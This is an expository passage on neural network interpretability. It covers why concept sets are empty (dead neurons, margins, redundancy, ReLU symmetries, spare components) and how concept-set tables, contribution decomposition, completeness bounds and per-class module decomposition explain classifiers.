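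*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) used a different test for dead neurons on two models trained with Muon, a popular training algorithm. It counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of the median for its layer and its share of Muon's updates was below 1% of the average.

| Model | Neurons examined | Dead | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | First layer | 23.35% | Singh and Sajjad |
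| OPT-6.7B | A middle layer | 0.24% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | First layer | 21.51% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | First layer | 0.05% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | First layer | 0.00% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Rnj-1 | All layers | 1.07% | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Laguna-XS.2 | First layer | 28.58% | Dewulf and colleagues |

When a model has many dead neurons, most are in the early layers. Singh and Sajjad think this is because early layers detect simple features that each occur rarely. If so, more varied data should activate many of these neurons. Dewulf and colleagues counted the dead neurons in Rnj-1 on each of four collections covering web text, code and mathematics. They found between 5,626 and 5,633 on each, and more than 99% of these were dead on all four. This is good evidence that the network, not the choice of data, causes dead neurons, at least in this model.

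Dewulf and colleagues attribute dead neurons to the Muon optimizer. Under Muon, a neuron that receives small gradients also gets small updates, so it learns slowly and keeps receiving small gradients. When they made the updates more even across neurons in their own models, the dead neurons disappeared and the models predicted text better. They call their results on other people's models preliminary, partly because it is hard to tell from the finished network alone whether a neuron is dead or has settled into a stable role. Muon can't explain the dead neurons in OPT and Phi-2, because those models are older than the optimizer.

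Being dead is not quite the same as having an empty concept. Singh and Sajjad would count a neuron as dead if its output were always 0.08. But if its output weight is 10, the neuron adds 0.8 to the score, and changing that weight by 20% changes every score by 0.16.

A concept set can also be empty because we collected too few inputs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that rare features often look dead within a single batch of text. It therefore counts a unit as dead only if the unit stays inactive over 10,000 training steps, which cover at least ten million words or word fragments. It also measures how many dead units become active in the next 10,000 steps. Similarly, we could collect a second batch of inputs and check how many empty concept sets gain members.

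### Changes too small to alter a label

A label-change set can be empty even when a component affects many scores. Suppose we change the output weights of $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 5% instead of 20%. For $h_1$, the score moves by 0.1 on A, 0.055 on C and 0.045 on F. For $h_2$, it moves by 0.1 on B and 0.055 on D. With the threshold still at 0.05, the score-change sets are {A, C} and {B, D}. But A and B have margins of 1, and every other input has a margin of at least 0.1, so no label changes and both label-change sets are empty.

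For a finite data set without ties, every label-change set becomes empty if the change is small enough. The proof is short:

1. Let the inputs be $x_1, \dots, x_n$. There are no ties, so every margin $m(x_i; \theta)$ is positive.
2. The scores of an ordinary network depend continuously on its parameters, and so do the gaps between them. For each input $x_i$, there is therefore a distance $r_i > 0$ such that the predicted class stays ahead of all its rivals as long as the parameters move by less than $r_i$.
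3. Let $r$ be the smallest of $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Since there are finitely many of these distances and all are positive, $r$ is positive too.
4. If the parameters move by less than $r$, in any direction, every input keeps its label. For components of length 1, every label-change set is therefore empty when $\varepsilon < r$.

Both conditions are necessary. The input (2, 0) has a score of exactly 0, which counts as negative, and raising the output weight of $h_1$ by any amount makes it positive. With infinitely many inputs, the smallest distance may be zero. For inputs of the form $(x_1, 0)$ with $x_1$ above 2, the margin is $x_1 - 2$ and $h_1$ is $x_1 - 1$, so the smallest change that flips the label is

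$$\frac{x_1 - 2}{x_1 - 1}$$

This is about 9% at 2.1, 1% at 2.01 and 0.1% at 2.001. However small a change we choose, it flips the label of some possible input. The label-change set of $h_1$'s output weight is therefore never empty over all possible inputs, although it is empty on any finite collection without ties if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

The proof doesn't give the value of $r$, but the bound from Evans and Tanner can provide a safe estimate. If only the two output weights vary, the bound guarantees that any change shorter than about 0.064 leaves the labels of all six inputs the same. The shortest change that flips a label has a length of about 0.091.

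*Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) proves that, for almost every input, small enough changes to the weights leave the same ReLU neurons on and off. For any finite set of such inputs, there is a range of small changes within which no neuron switches for any of them. This is useful because neurons that switch on can make the margin test fail.

A score-change set with a fixed threshold also becomes empty once the change is small enough, but we can lower the threshold in proportion to the change. In the two-neuron network, this keeps the set the same however small the change becomes. A label-change set has no threshold to lower. So if the label-change set is empty and the score-change set isn't, the margins are the reason. The smallest change that flips each input's label then shows how far the network is from a different prediction for that input.

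### Components with a backup

Two components can also make each other's concept sets empty. This happens with the redundant pair from the discussion of causal importance, $y = \min(1, a + b)$, when both components supply 1 on every input.

| Change | $a + b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Cut $a$ by 10% | 1.9 | 1 |
| Remove $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Cut both by 10% | 1.8 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
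| Remove $a$ and cut $b$ by 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each component looks useless on its own, and small changes to both together don't help, because cutting both by 10% leaves the output at 1. To see their effect, we have to remove both, or remove one and then change the other slightly. Once $a$ is removed, $b$ has no backup, and its concept set goes from empty to containing every input. If one component supplied the whole 2, removing it would reduce the output to 0, so removal distinguishes a component with a backup from one that is merely stronger than necessary.

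It is hard to know which components to remove together. Bushnaq and colleagues found 9,972 subcomponents in use in their language model, and these form about 50 million pairs. Testing every pair would still miss cases in which three components can each do the same job. An adversarial search for damaging combinations, like the one in VPD, is a more practical way to look for backups, though it can also miss some.

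*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching off a random 15% of a language model's neurons had little effect on performance. Switching off less than 2% did more damage when the neurons came from groups that work together. The small effect of the random test is consistent with widespread redundancy, but those neurons may instead have been irrelevant to the tasks.

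Singh and Sajjad measure redundancy by counting pairs of neurons whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.8. They found 907,352 such pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. But similar activations don't imply an empty concept. If the output were the average $(a + b)/2$ of two identical components, changing either one by 10% would still move the output by 0.05. A backup makes a component's concept empty only if the rest of the network can compensate for the change.

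### Changes that cancel out for every input

ReLU neurons have a symmetry that creates empty concepts even when every parameter is in use. For any positive number $c$,

$$\max(0,\, cz) = c \max(0,\, z)$$

We can therefore multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$, and its outgoing weights by $1/c$, without changing what the network computes. This is why every score stayed the same when we shrank $h_1$ to a fifth of its size and raised its output weight to 5.

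A component that changes these parameters in the right proportions has almost no effect. Suppose we raise the incoming weight of $h_1$ by 10%, make its bias 10% more negative, and lower its output weight by 10%. For small changes, the effects on A's score are approximately 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, which add up to zero. More exactly, the neuron's contribution is multiplied by

$$(1 + \varepsilon)(1 - \varepsilon) = 1 - \varepsilon^2$$

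With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A's score moves by 0.02 and the others move by less, so at a threshold of 0.05 the concept set is empty. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, A's score moves by 0.08 and the set is {A}. The scores still move slightly because a component changes parameters along a straight line, while the symmetry follows a curve. When the incoming weight and bias grow by 20%, the output weight would have to fall to about 0.833 to preserve the function exactly, but the component lowers it to 0.8.

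Each of the three parameters has a non-empty concept set of its own, so the empty set doesn't mean that any of them is unused. New data won't change this result, whereas it could for a component that merely does nothing on the current data. The best check for symmetry is to apply the exact rescaling and confirm that all outputs stay the same.

A network's parameters can move in some directions, called degenerate directions, without affecting its performance. A network has at least one for each ReLU neuron. Attention layers in many language models have them too, because doubling every query and halving every key leaves their products unchanged. Chrisman and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the shape of parameter space influences learning. According to this theory, large networks have many degenerate directions, and training tends to end up where there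 are many of them.

They add their own hypothesis that a network has more degenerate directions if we consider only part of the data. This would explain why concept sets are often small. For an input outside a component's concept set, the component is a degenerate direction, or close to one. If it is degenerate for all inputs, its concept set is empty. But a component whose changes leave only the average performance the same may still have a non-empty concept set, because a change could make some outputs better and others worse by the same amount.

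### Too few inputs to constrain the parameters

There are also directions with no effect simply because the data set is small. Suppose a network has $N$ parameters and we test it on $n$ inputs, with $k$ outputs for each. Every output has one gradient, so there are $nk$ gradients in total. We can stack them as the rows of a matrix $J$ with $N$ columns. A direction $v$ has no first-order effect, meaning that the slope of every output along it is zero, if

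$$Jv = 0$$

This is a system of $nk$ linear equations with $N$ unknowns. Each equation can remove at most one independent direction from the solutions, so at least $N - nk$ remain. With 1,000 parameters, 50 inputs and 10 outputs, there are 500 equations, which leaves at least 500 independent directions with no first-order effect. If the outputs vary smoothly with the parameters, the effects of these directions shrink with the square of $\varepsilon$, so their score-change sets are empty for small enough changes.

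The original two-neuron network has nine parameters, counting the constant −1 and the two incoming weights that are zero. The six inputs give six equations, so at least three directions have no first-order effect. In fact there are four, because the gradient on F is a linear combination of the gradients on A and C and adds no constraint. Two of the four are the symmetries of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The other two are the weights from $x_2$ to $h_1$ and from $x_1$ to $h_2$, which have no effect because $x_2$ is zero on all the inputs that activate $h_1$, and $x_1$ is zero on all those that activate $h_2$.

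More data separates these cases. If we add the input (2, 2), both zero weights begin to matter, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount still has no effect. If we also add (3, 2), that change has an effect too. Only the two symmetries remain, and no further inputs can remove them.

For language models, the counting argument guarantees directions with no effect only for a small amount of text, because there are so many outputs. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters and 50,277 possible next words or word fragments. After about 1,330 positions, less than three full-length texts for this model, there are more equations than parameters, and the argument no longer proves that such directions exist. They can still exist, because many of the equations may repeat one another, as they did for F.

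Matena and Raffel provide some evidence that the outputs on a single input constrain few directions in practice. For $k$ classes, a Fisher matrix can be sensitive to at most $k - 1$ independent directions, because the probabilities add up to 1. On two tasks with many possible answers, they kept only four directions per input, and their tests suggest that such small numbers preserve much of the useful information. Their 133,838 trivia questions therefore give at most about 535,000 directions, while the model has 360 million parameters. The approximation ignores weaker effects, so the remaining directions may still have some effect.

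The counting argument shows that empty directions exist, but not that any particular component is one of them. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ have equal activations on every input, raising one output weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect, but changing either weight alone does. Changing the weights along most randomly chosen directions would also have an effect. The argument therefore poorly explains why a particular neuron or weight has an empty concept, but better explains why a method that is free to choose any direction might find components with no effect.

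### Spare components in a decomposition

The researcher has to choose how many components a decomposition method looks for, and may choose more than the network needs. Suppose we split the network's two output weights, (1, 1), into three components. The method could return (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which add up correctly. Strengthening the third component by 20% changes nothing because its weights are all zero. We can identify this cause from the component's size, and confirm it by checking that the other two components reproduce the network by themselves.

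An unused component can also have a non-empty concept set. L3D gives every direction a length of 1, so its third direction might be $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. L3D may never use this direction to rebuild a gradient, but moving the parameters along it by 0.2 still shifts A's score by about 0.28. The 40% of directions that Chrisman and colleagues found unused in their image classifier therefore may not all have empty concepts. Checking this would require moving the parameters along each one.

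VPD also left about three-quarters of its subcomponents unused. Each of the model's four layers had room for 9,728 subcomponents, and the share in use was 38% in the first layer, 9% in the second, 20% in the third and 36% in the fourth. Most of the unused ones were probably spares, since the number of frequently used subcomponents barely changed when the researchers provided more or less room. Some may be needed only rarely. A subcomponent that is fully necessary at only one position in two million would count as unused, because its average causal importance would be below the cut-off of one millionth.

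In other methods, the unused share depends heavily on the settings. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for a medical search system and counted the directions that were never active on its texts and queries. With 9,216 directions, 29.4% were unused when each text could activate 64 of them, but only 4.1% when it could activate 256. The paper also added a training goal that makes unused directions reconstruct what the others miss. With the limit of 64, this reduced the unused share to about 0.4%, although the result varied a lot between runs. Chrisman and colleagues suggest trying a similar goal for L3D.

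These percentages mainly reflect the decomposition method and are weak evidence of how much of the original network is idle. A low percentage also doesn't prove that the researcher chose a good number of components. With a method like NPEFF, components tend to split into narrower ones as their number increases, so few will have empty concepts even if the researcher asks for far too many components.

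### How much we can conclude from an empty set

An empty set shows that no output changed by more than the threshold on the inputs we tried, for the size of change we used. If the inputs are a random sample, we can say a little more. Suppose a component would affect a fraction $p$ of all inputs from the same source. The probability that $n$ random inputs include none of them is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

For $n = 10{,}000$, this probability drops below 5% when $p$ is above about 0.03%. An empty set on 10,000 random inputs is therefore decent evidence that the component affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from that source. It isn't evidence about inputs from other sources or about larger changes.

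A component that affects very few inputs can still be important. Suppose we change the output weight of $h_3$ from 1 to −100. Its concept set on the original six inputs is still empty, and deleting the neuron changes none of the six predictions. But on (6, 6), the score is −191 with the neuron and 9 without it. If the network approved payments and $h_3$ blocked unusually large ones, we would have deleted that safeguard because our data contained no large payments.

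## How do concept sets explain a classifier?

A single concept set covers only part of what a classifier does. To explain the classifier's decisions, we can combine the sets in a table with one row per input and one column per component. The next table does this for the two output weights of the two-neuron network. An entry is "score" if changing the weight by 20% changes the input's score by more than 0.05, and "score and label" if it also changes the predicted class.

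| Input | Prediction | Output weight of $h_1$ | Output weight of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 0) | positive | score | — |
| B (0, 3) | positive | — | score |
| C (2.1, 0) | positive | score and label | — |
| D (0, 2.1) | positive | — | score and label |
| E (0, 0) | negative | — | — |
| F (1.9, 0) | negative | score and label | — |

### Reading the rows and columns

Each row explains one decision. A's score depends on $h_1$ and not on $h_2$, so A is positive because its $x_1$ is large. A stays positive after a 20% change because its margin is wide. C is positive for the same reason as A, but its margin is so small that the same change makes it negative.

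E is in none of the sets. Neither neuron is active on E, so its score is just the constant, −1. The network classifies every input as negative unless the neurons outweigh the constant, so it classifies E as negative. If we add a column for the constant, E's row is no longer empty, but a 20% change still doesn't alter its label.

An empty row can have other causes. The table may leave out the component that matters, the effect may be just below the threshold, or other components may take over when one is removed. We can check for these by adding columns, lowering the threshold and removing several components at once.

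F is in the concept set of $h_1$, but it is classified as negative despite $h_1$. The neuron adds 0.9 to F's score, which pushes it towards "positive", and the constant narrowly outweighs this. Being in a concept set means only that the output depends on the component, so an explanation also needs the direction of the effect.

Each column describes one component, and comparing the columns with the predictions shows which components a class depends on. The positive inputs are A, B, C and D. The column for $h_1$ covers A and C, and the column for $h_2$ covers B and D, so either a large $x_1$ or a large $x_2$ can make an input positive. The comparison must also include the direction of each component's effect. The component $h_1$ pushes all its members towards "positive", but its set contains half of the positive inputs and half of the negative ones, so counting members alone might suggest that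 $h_1$ has nothing to do with the class.

### Inputs in several sets

No input in the table is in two sets, but concept sets often overlap. Take the inputs (1.7, 1.7) and (3, 3), which activate both neurons. On both inputs, changing either output weight by 20% moves the score by more than 0.05, so both belong to both score-change sets. Their decisions are nevertheless quite different:

| Input | Score | Score without $h_1$ | Score without $h_2$ |
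|---|---|---|---|
| (1.7, 1.7) | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first input is positive only because both neurons are active. For the second, either neuron would be enough. Two entries in a row can therefore mean that both are needed or that either is enough, and we have to remove the components separately to find out which.

When neurons overlap, label-change sets can also miss their combined effect. On the input (1.6, 1.6), each neuron outputs 0.6 and the score is 0.2. Weakening one output weight by 20% lowers the score to 0.08, so the label stays positive and the input is in neither label-change set. Weakening both weights by 20% lowers the score to −0.04, which flips the label.

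A large network has too many possible combinations to manage. A table for the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would have 9,972 columns, with about 205 entries in a typical row. Nobody can read millions of such rows, so researchers either combine the rows of each class or look for columns that tend to have entries in the same rows.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

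An early experiment combined the rows by class. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which responds to the same pattern at every position in the picture. They removed units by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it still distinguished each kind of scene from all the others. They balanced this test so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

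The four units most important for classifying ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The next table shows the effect of removing larger groups of units.

| Units kept in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | — |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
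| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The network's ability to recognise ski resorts depends mostly on about 4% of the layer's units. Removing them almost destroys this ability but barely affects overall accuracy. Other classes showed a similar pattern. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each of the 365 classes in turn, accuracy on the class dropped to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on other images, so they did not just pick units that happened to matter in the test.

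But the 20 units are sufficient only for telling ski resorts from other scenes. With the rest of the layer removed, the network gets just 2.1% right when it has to choose among all 365 classes. Bau and colleagues also ranked each unit by the damage from removing it alone. This would give a low rank to a unit whose job another unit can do, even if removing both would do serious damage.

Averages over a class can also hide how the network reached a particular decision. The house unit matters for ski resorts in general, but the network's decision about a photograph of an empty slope may not depend on it. To explain that decision, we need the photograph's own row.

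### Contribution decomposition

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) applies contribution decomposition (CODEC) to ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 50,000 photographs, the method calculates how much every channel in a layer contributes to the score of the predicted class. (A channel is the same kind of component as Bau and colleagues' units.) These contributions form a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each channel. CODEC groups the columns and keeps the rows separate.

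Melander and colleagues calculated the contributions with integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline, such as a blank image, and moves to the real image in small steps. At each step it multiplies the slope of the output by the size of the step, and it adds up the results. They used ten steps and split the total among the channels that the effect passes through.

Adding up slopes along a path can reveal effects that a small change misses. Suppose that the output is $\min(1, a)$ and that $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 2 along the path. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the contribution is 1, the whole output. A slight change at $a = 2$, however, has no effect. Contributions are therefore closer to the effects of removal than to concept sets for small changes.

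Melander and colleagues next looked for groups of channels that contribute together, which they call modes. They trained a sparse autoencoder with three times as many modes as channels to rebuild each row of the table from a few modes. Averaged over layers, the rebuilt tables accounted for about 85% of the variation in the contributions.

The training didn't use class labels, but many of the modes matched classes. Melander and colleagues checked this by correlating each mode's strength on the 50,000 images with membership in each class. Modes matched classes better than single channels did. Modes of contributions also matched classes better than modes the same procedure found in the channels' activations, especially in the middle layers.

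To test whether a class depends on the modes that match it, they also removed channels. For the class "black widow", they removed the channels with the largest weights in the two best-matching modes, about 2% of the layer. The network mostly stopped recognising black widows, while its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, choosing channels by their contributions worked better than choosing them by their activations, and fewer removals were enough to stop the network recognising a class.

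The difference between activations and contributions was even clearer in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. Modes of activations matched classes better than modes of contributions did in the values that pass from one block to the next. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels picked by activations hurt other classes more than the class they matched. Those channels distinguished the class from others quite well, but the network apparently didn't use them to support it. This is strong evidence against explaining a decision by whatever is active.

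Overall, removal worked less well in the vision transformer than in ResNet-50. One reason is that each transformer block adds its results to a stream of information from earlier blocks. Removing a whole attention layer, or all the neurons in a block's neuron layer, usually lowers the network's performance by only about 10%, because the stream still carries what earlier blocks computed. The contributions of such a layer therefore make up only part of the output.

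CODEC's modes also leave out some of what a row should contain. Melander and colleagues built them only from positive contributions, so the modes omit channels that work against the prediction, as $h_1$ does on F. Contributions to the predicted class's score can also miss channels that affect its margin over other classes. A channel that lowers only the "tarantula" score may be the reason "black widow" comes first, but its contribution to the "black widow" score is zero. Melander and colleagues tried a contrastive target in place of the top score and found similarly sparse contributions, but their main removal tests use the top score.

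### Do the listed concepts reproduce the classifier?

An explanation is complete if its concepts are enough to reproduce what the classifier does. The sets in the table at the start of this section fail this test. A, C and F belong to exactly the same score-change set, but A and C are positive and F is negative. Any rule that uses only membership in the score-change sets must give all three the same class and so misclassifies at least one. Adding the label-change sets separates A from C, but C and F still have identical entries.

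The table doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds. On A, C and F, $h_1$ outputs 2, 1.1 and 0.9, and the boundary lies between the last two. We can calculate every score exactly from both neurons' outputs and the constant. Concept sets are therefore useful for finding out what a decision depends on, but we usually need numbers to reproduce it.

Kůr and colleagues measure completeness for concepts that have such numerical values. They divide a classifier into an early part, which turns the input into activations, and a late part, which turns the activations into scores. An encoder summarises the activations as a list of concept values, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the list. Three errors then matter, each of them a root-mean-square average over the inputs:

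- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the original scores and the scores that the late part gives for the rebuilt activations.
- The completeness error is the smallest error with which any function at all could calculate the original scores from the concept values.

Kůr and colleagues prove that

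$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

where $L$ limits how far the scores can move per unit of change in the activations. The left-hand inequality holds because the decoder followed by the late part is one of the functions that the completeness error allows. The right-hand one holds because the late part cannot magnify a mistake in the activations by more than $L$.

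Suppose we list only one concept for the two-neuron network, the output of $h_1$, and the decoder sets $h_2$ to zero. The rebuilt activations are wrong by 2 on B and by 1.1 on D, which gives a reconstruction error of 0.93. The scores are wrong by the same amounts, so the fidelity error is also 0.93. $L$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the theorem's upper bound on the fidelity error is looser, at 1.32.

The completeness error is smaller because we can choose a better function. A, C and F have different values of $h_1$, so a function can return the exact score for each. B, D and E all have an $h_1$ of zero, so the function must return the same value for all three. The best choice is their average score, 0.03, which leaves a completeness error of 0.58.

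This freedom to choose any function is also a weakness. If each concept were a serial number for one input in the data, a function could look up every score, and the completeness error would be zero even though the concepts explained nothing. The fidelity error is harder to reduce this way because it uses the network's own late part. But a perfect decoder could still rebuild the activations from concepts that make no sense to anyone, and Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover whether the concepts are meaningful.

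Measures of concept sets also differ in what the concepts are supposed to reproduce. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score based on how accurately the concepts predict the correct labels. Kůr and colleagues instead compare the predictions made from the concepts with the classifier's own outputs. The second choice is better for explaining a classifier, because concepts that give the right answer where the classifier is wrong would score well on the first measure but explain the classifier's mistake poorly.

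Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on ResNet-50 with 25,000 photographs in each of three runs. They used five ways of finding concepts, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. All the bounds held, but they were loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit when they divided the network just before its last layer, and about a tenth when they divided it slightly earlier. Most of the reconstruction errors lay in directions that had little effect on the scores, whereas $L$ has to allow for the worst direction. Replacing the decoder and late part with other functions reduced the error by at most about 9%. Because the bounds are loose, measuring the fidelity error directly is a better way to judge how complete a list of concepts is, and it requires only running the late part on the rebuilt activations.

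### Do the contributions add up?

Kůr and colleagues also ask whether a fixed baseline plus the concepts' contributions to one prediction equals the output, a property they call attribution completeness. For A, $h_1$ contributes 2, $h_2$ contributes 0, and the baseline is −1, so the total is A's score of 1.

They compare three ways of calculating a concept's contribution. Insertion adds the concept to an empty list and records the change in the output. Occlusion removes the concept from the full list and records the change. The third rule multiplies the concept's value by the slope of the output. All three agree when the scores are a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant, as in the two-neuron network, but otherwise they can disagree badly. The next table compares the three rules, along with the integrated gradients that CODEC uses, on the redundant pair with output $\min(1, a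 + b)$ when both components supply 1.

| Rule | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value times slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Insertion counts the same effect twice, and the next two rules miss it. Integrated gradients give the right total, but splitting it equally between the two components is a convention, since either one alone would have been enough to produce the effect. When contributions add up to the output, the explanation accounts for all of it, but we still don't know what would happen if we removed one of the components.

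In the tests on ResNet-50, the contributions added up almost exactly to the rebuilt scores for the four methods whose decoders are weighted sums, so their only error was the fidelity error. For the fifth method, whose decoder is more complicated, the theoretical limit on the error was hundreds of times larger than the real error, which made it almost useless as a guarantee.

Methods that decompose parameters have a counterpart to completeness. Bushnaq and colleagues want the components marked as important for an input to be enough to compute the model's output on that input. Their own decomposition is incomplete in this sense, because keeping only those components made the language model's predictions much worse.

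### Cutting a classifier into one module per class

All the errors so far are averages over many inputs, so a decomposition can look accurate while getting many close decisions wrong. Suppose a decomposition of the two-neuron network makes both output weights 10% too small. C and D turn negative, and the other four inputs keep their labels. The decomposition then disagrees with the original on a third of all inputs, but on two of the three with the smallest margins (C, D and F). In a realistic data set, where most inputs are far from the boundary, the average error would be much lower, but the close decisions would be wrong just as often.

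This problem affects a line of work that cuts a classifier into modules, one per class, so that engineers can reuse or replace a class without retraining the network. Pan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, extended the idea from simple networks to image classifiers. The procedure for one class is roughly as follows:

1. Run the network on training images of the class, and remove the neurons that stay at zero on all of them.
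2. Run it on an equally large sample of images from the other classes, and restore some of the removed neurons, so that the module can also recognise what doesn't belong to its class.
3. Merge the outputs for all the other classes into a single "something else" output, and remove neurons that only serve that output.

To classify a new image, the modules vote. On nine combinations of network and data set, the modules together were on average 1.77 percentage points less accurate than the original network. The drop in accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 6.7 points. The average similarity between a module and the full network was 0.63, on a scale where 1 means identical. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training (2024)* instead prepares the modules while the network is still learning, and can replace a weak module with a better one for the same class from another network.

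These results are good enough for some engineering purposes, but they are weak evidence that a module contains what its class depends on. Pan's first step keeps every neuron that is active on the class, including those whose effect a later layer blocks. The similarity score compares each module with the full network, not with the other modules, so two modules could be nearly the same. Accuracy on test images can stay the same even if many close decisions change, as long as there are as many new correct answers as new mistakes.

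### Testing decisions near the boundary

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* replaces test accuracy with a stricter requirement. It first defines a neighbourhood of the decision boundary, which contains all inputs within a certain distance of it. Nobody can calculate this distance for a large network, so the experiments use the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins. A decomposition passes if it meets three conditions:

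- Its predictions differ from the original network's on at most 10% of the inputs near the boundary.
- No two components overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units that both use divided by the number that at least one uses.
- Every component is at least 30% smaller than the original network.

The last two conditions are necessary because a set of identical copies of the network would agree with it perfectly. Margins only approximate distances, because an input can have a small margin and still be far from the boundary if the scores change slowly around it.

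The paper's method, SAVED, starts with one copy of the network per class and learns which units it can remove from each copy, while the weights stay fixed. It trains on ordinary inputs and on artificial ones close to the decision boundary. To make the artificial inputs, it alters an input until the label changes, then repeatedly takes the midpoint between two inputs with different labels, which brings the pair closer to the boundary. In most experiments, it removes half of each copy's units. The combined prediction is the class whose copy gives the highest score.

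| Network | Task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small (language) | 14 categories of text (DBPedia-14) | 5.2% | 0.36 | pass |
| BERT-small (language) | 4 news topics (AG News) | 21.3% | 0.40 | fail |
| ResNet-34 (images) | 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | above 10% | below 0.5 | fail |
| DeiT-small (images) | 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | above 10% | below 0.5 | fail |

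Simpler ways of removing parts failed even on the task with 14 categories. When Wanda, a standard method for shrinking networks, removed individual weights, the resulting components disagreed with the original network on only 1% of the inputs near the boundary. But the 14 components had an overlap of 0.99, so they were nearly identical. When Wanda removed whole units instead, the overlap was still 0.99 and the disagreement rose to 38%. Wanda tends to keep the units that matter for every class rather than those that distinguish a class from its neighbours.

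The two image classifiers failed in every configuration. Removing whole units produced clearly different components but changed too many decisions. Removing individual weights could preserve the decisions, but only when the components were nearly identical. DeiT, a vision transformer, came somewhat closer to passing than ResNet-34, a convolutional network.

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* concludes that when a model's classes are separated, language transformers largely keep their decisions on inputs near the decision boundary, while vision models often do not. Its explanation is that the language model stores information about each class in a few separate units, whereas the vision models spread it over features that many classes share, so separating the classes damages those features. Bau and colleagues' finding that many units in their scene classifier were important for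 several classes fits this explanation of the vision models.

The evidence for the first half is thin, since it comes from one language model that passed on one task and failed on the other. The paper suggests that each boundary on the news task has to cover a broader range of meanings because there are only four topics, but notes that the two tasks also differ in subject and vocabulary. The vision models were tested on only one data set. So we can't yet tell whether the difference lies between language and images, between types of network, or just between these tasks.

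The low overlap is also weaker evidence for separate storage than it looks. If two components each kept a random half of the units, they would share a quarter of all units and together cover three-quarters, an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap on the successful task was 0.36. The language model may store each class in separate units, as the paper proposes, or it may have so much spare capacity that many different halves of it would work. Training the components from random halves and checking how much the results vary would help to distinguish these explanations.

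A decomposition can also pass as a whole when one of its components is bad. On the task with 14 categories, the components disagreed with the original on between 1.7% and 51% of the inputs near the boundary, with a median of 6.8%. The combined prediction was still accurate because the other components made up for the worst one, but anyone who used that component to explain its class would be wrong about half of the close decisions.

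Concept sets may still explain a network that fails the test. The limit on overlap makes sense for engineers who want to take a classifier apart, but an explanation doesn't require every class to have its own units. If ski resorts and glaciers both depend on a snow detector, its column has entries in both classes' rows. But the condition on close decisions is worth keeping. For each input with a small margin, we can keep only the components listed in its row, along with the constants, and check whether the label stays the same. If the label often changes, the table is missing something that those decisions depend on.

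## Can a concept set be given a human meaning?

A concept set is only a list of inputs, so someone still has to say what the inputs have in common. Suppose a slight change to a component affects 40 photographs, all showing a plane in a blue sky. The component may have learned "plane", "blue sky", or the combination of the two, and the photographs fit all three descriptions equally well.

### Why examples don't settle a meaning

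Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses this problem using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a concept's extension (the things it applies to) and its meaning, which also includes how it relates to other concepts. For example, the meaning of "cat" includes that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A set of examples is part of an extension, and many meanings can fit the same set.

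In another of Räz's examples, a network trained to recognise hangars may have a neuron that appears to respond to planes but is really responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz traces this worry to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we cannot work out exactly what a word refers to just from the situations in which people use it.

More examples of the same kind don't help much. There are 1,024 ways to sort ten new photographs into members and non-members, and the original 40 are compatible with all of them. But we can rule out particular rivals by building inputs on which they disagree:

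| New photograph | If the concept is "plane" | If it is "blue sky" | If it is "plane in a blue sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plane in a hangar | member | not a member | not a member |
| An empty blue sky | not a member | member | not a member |

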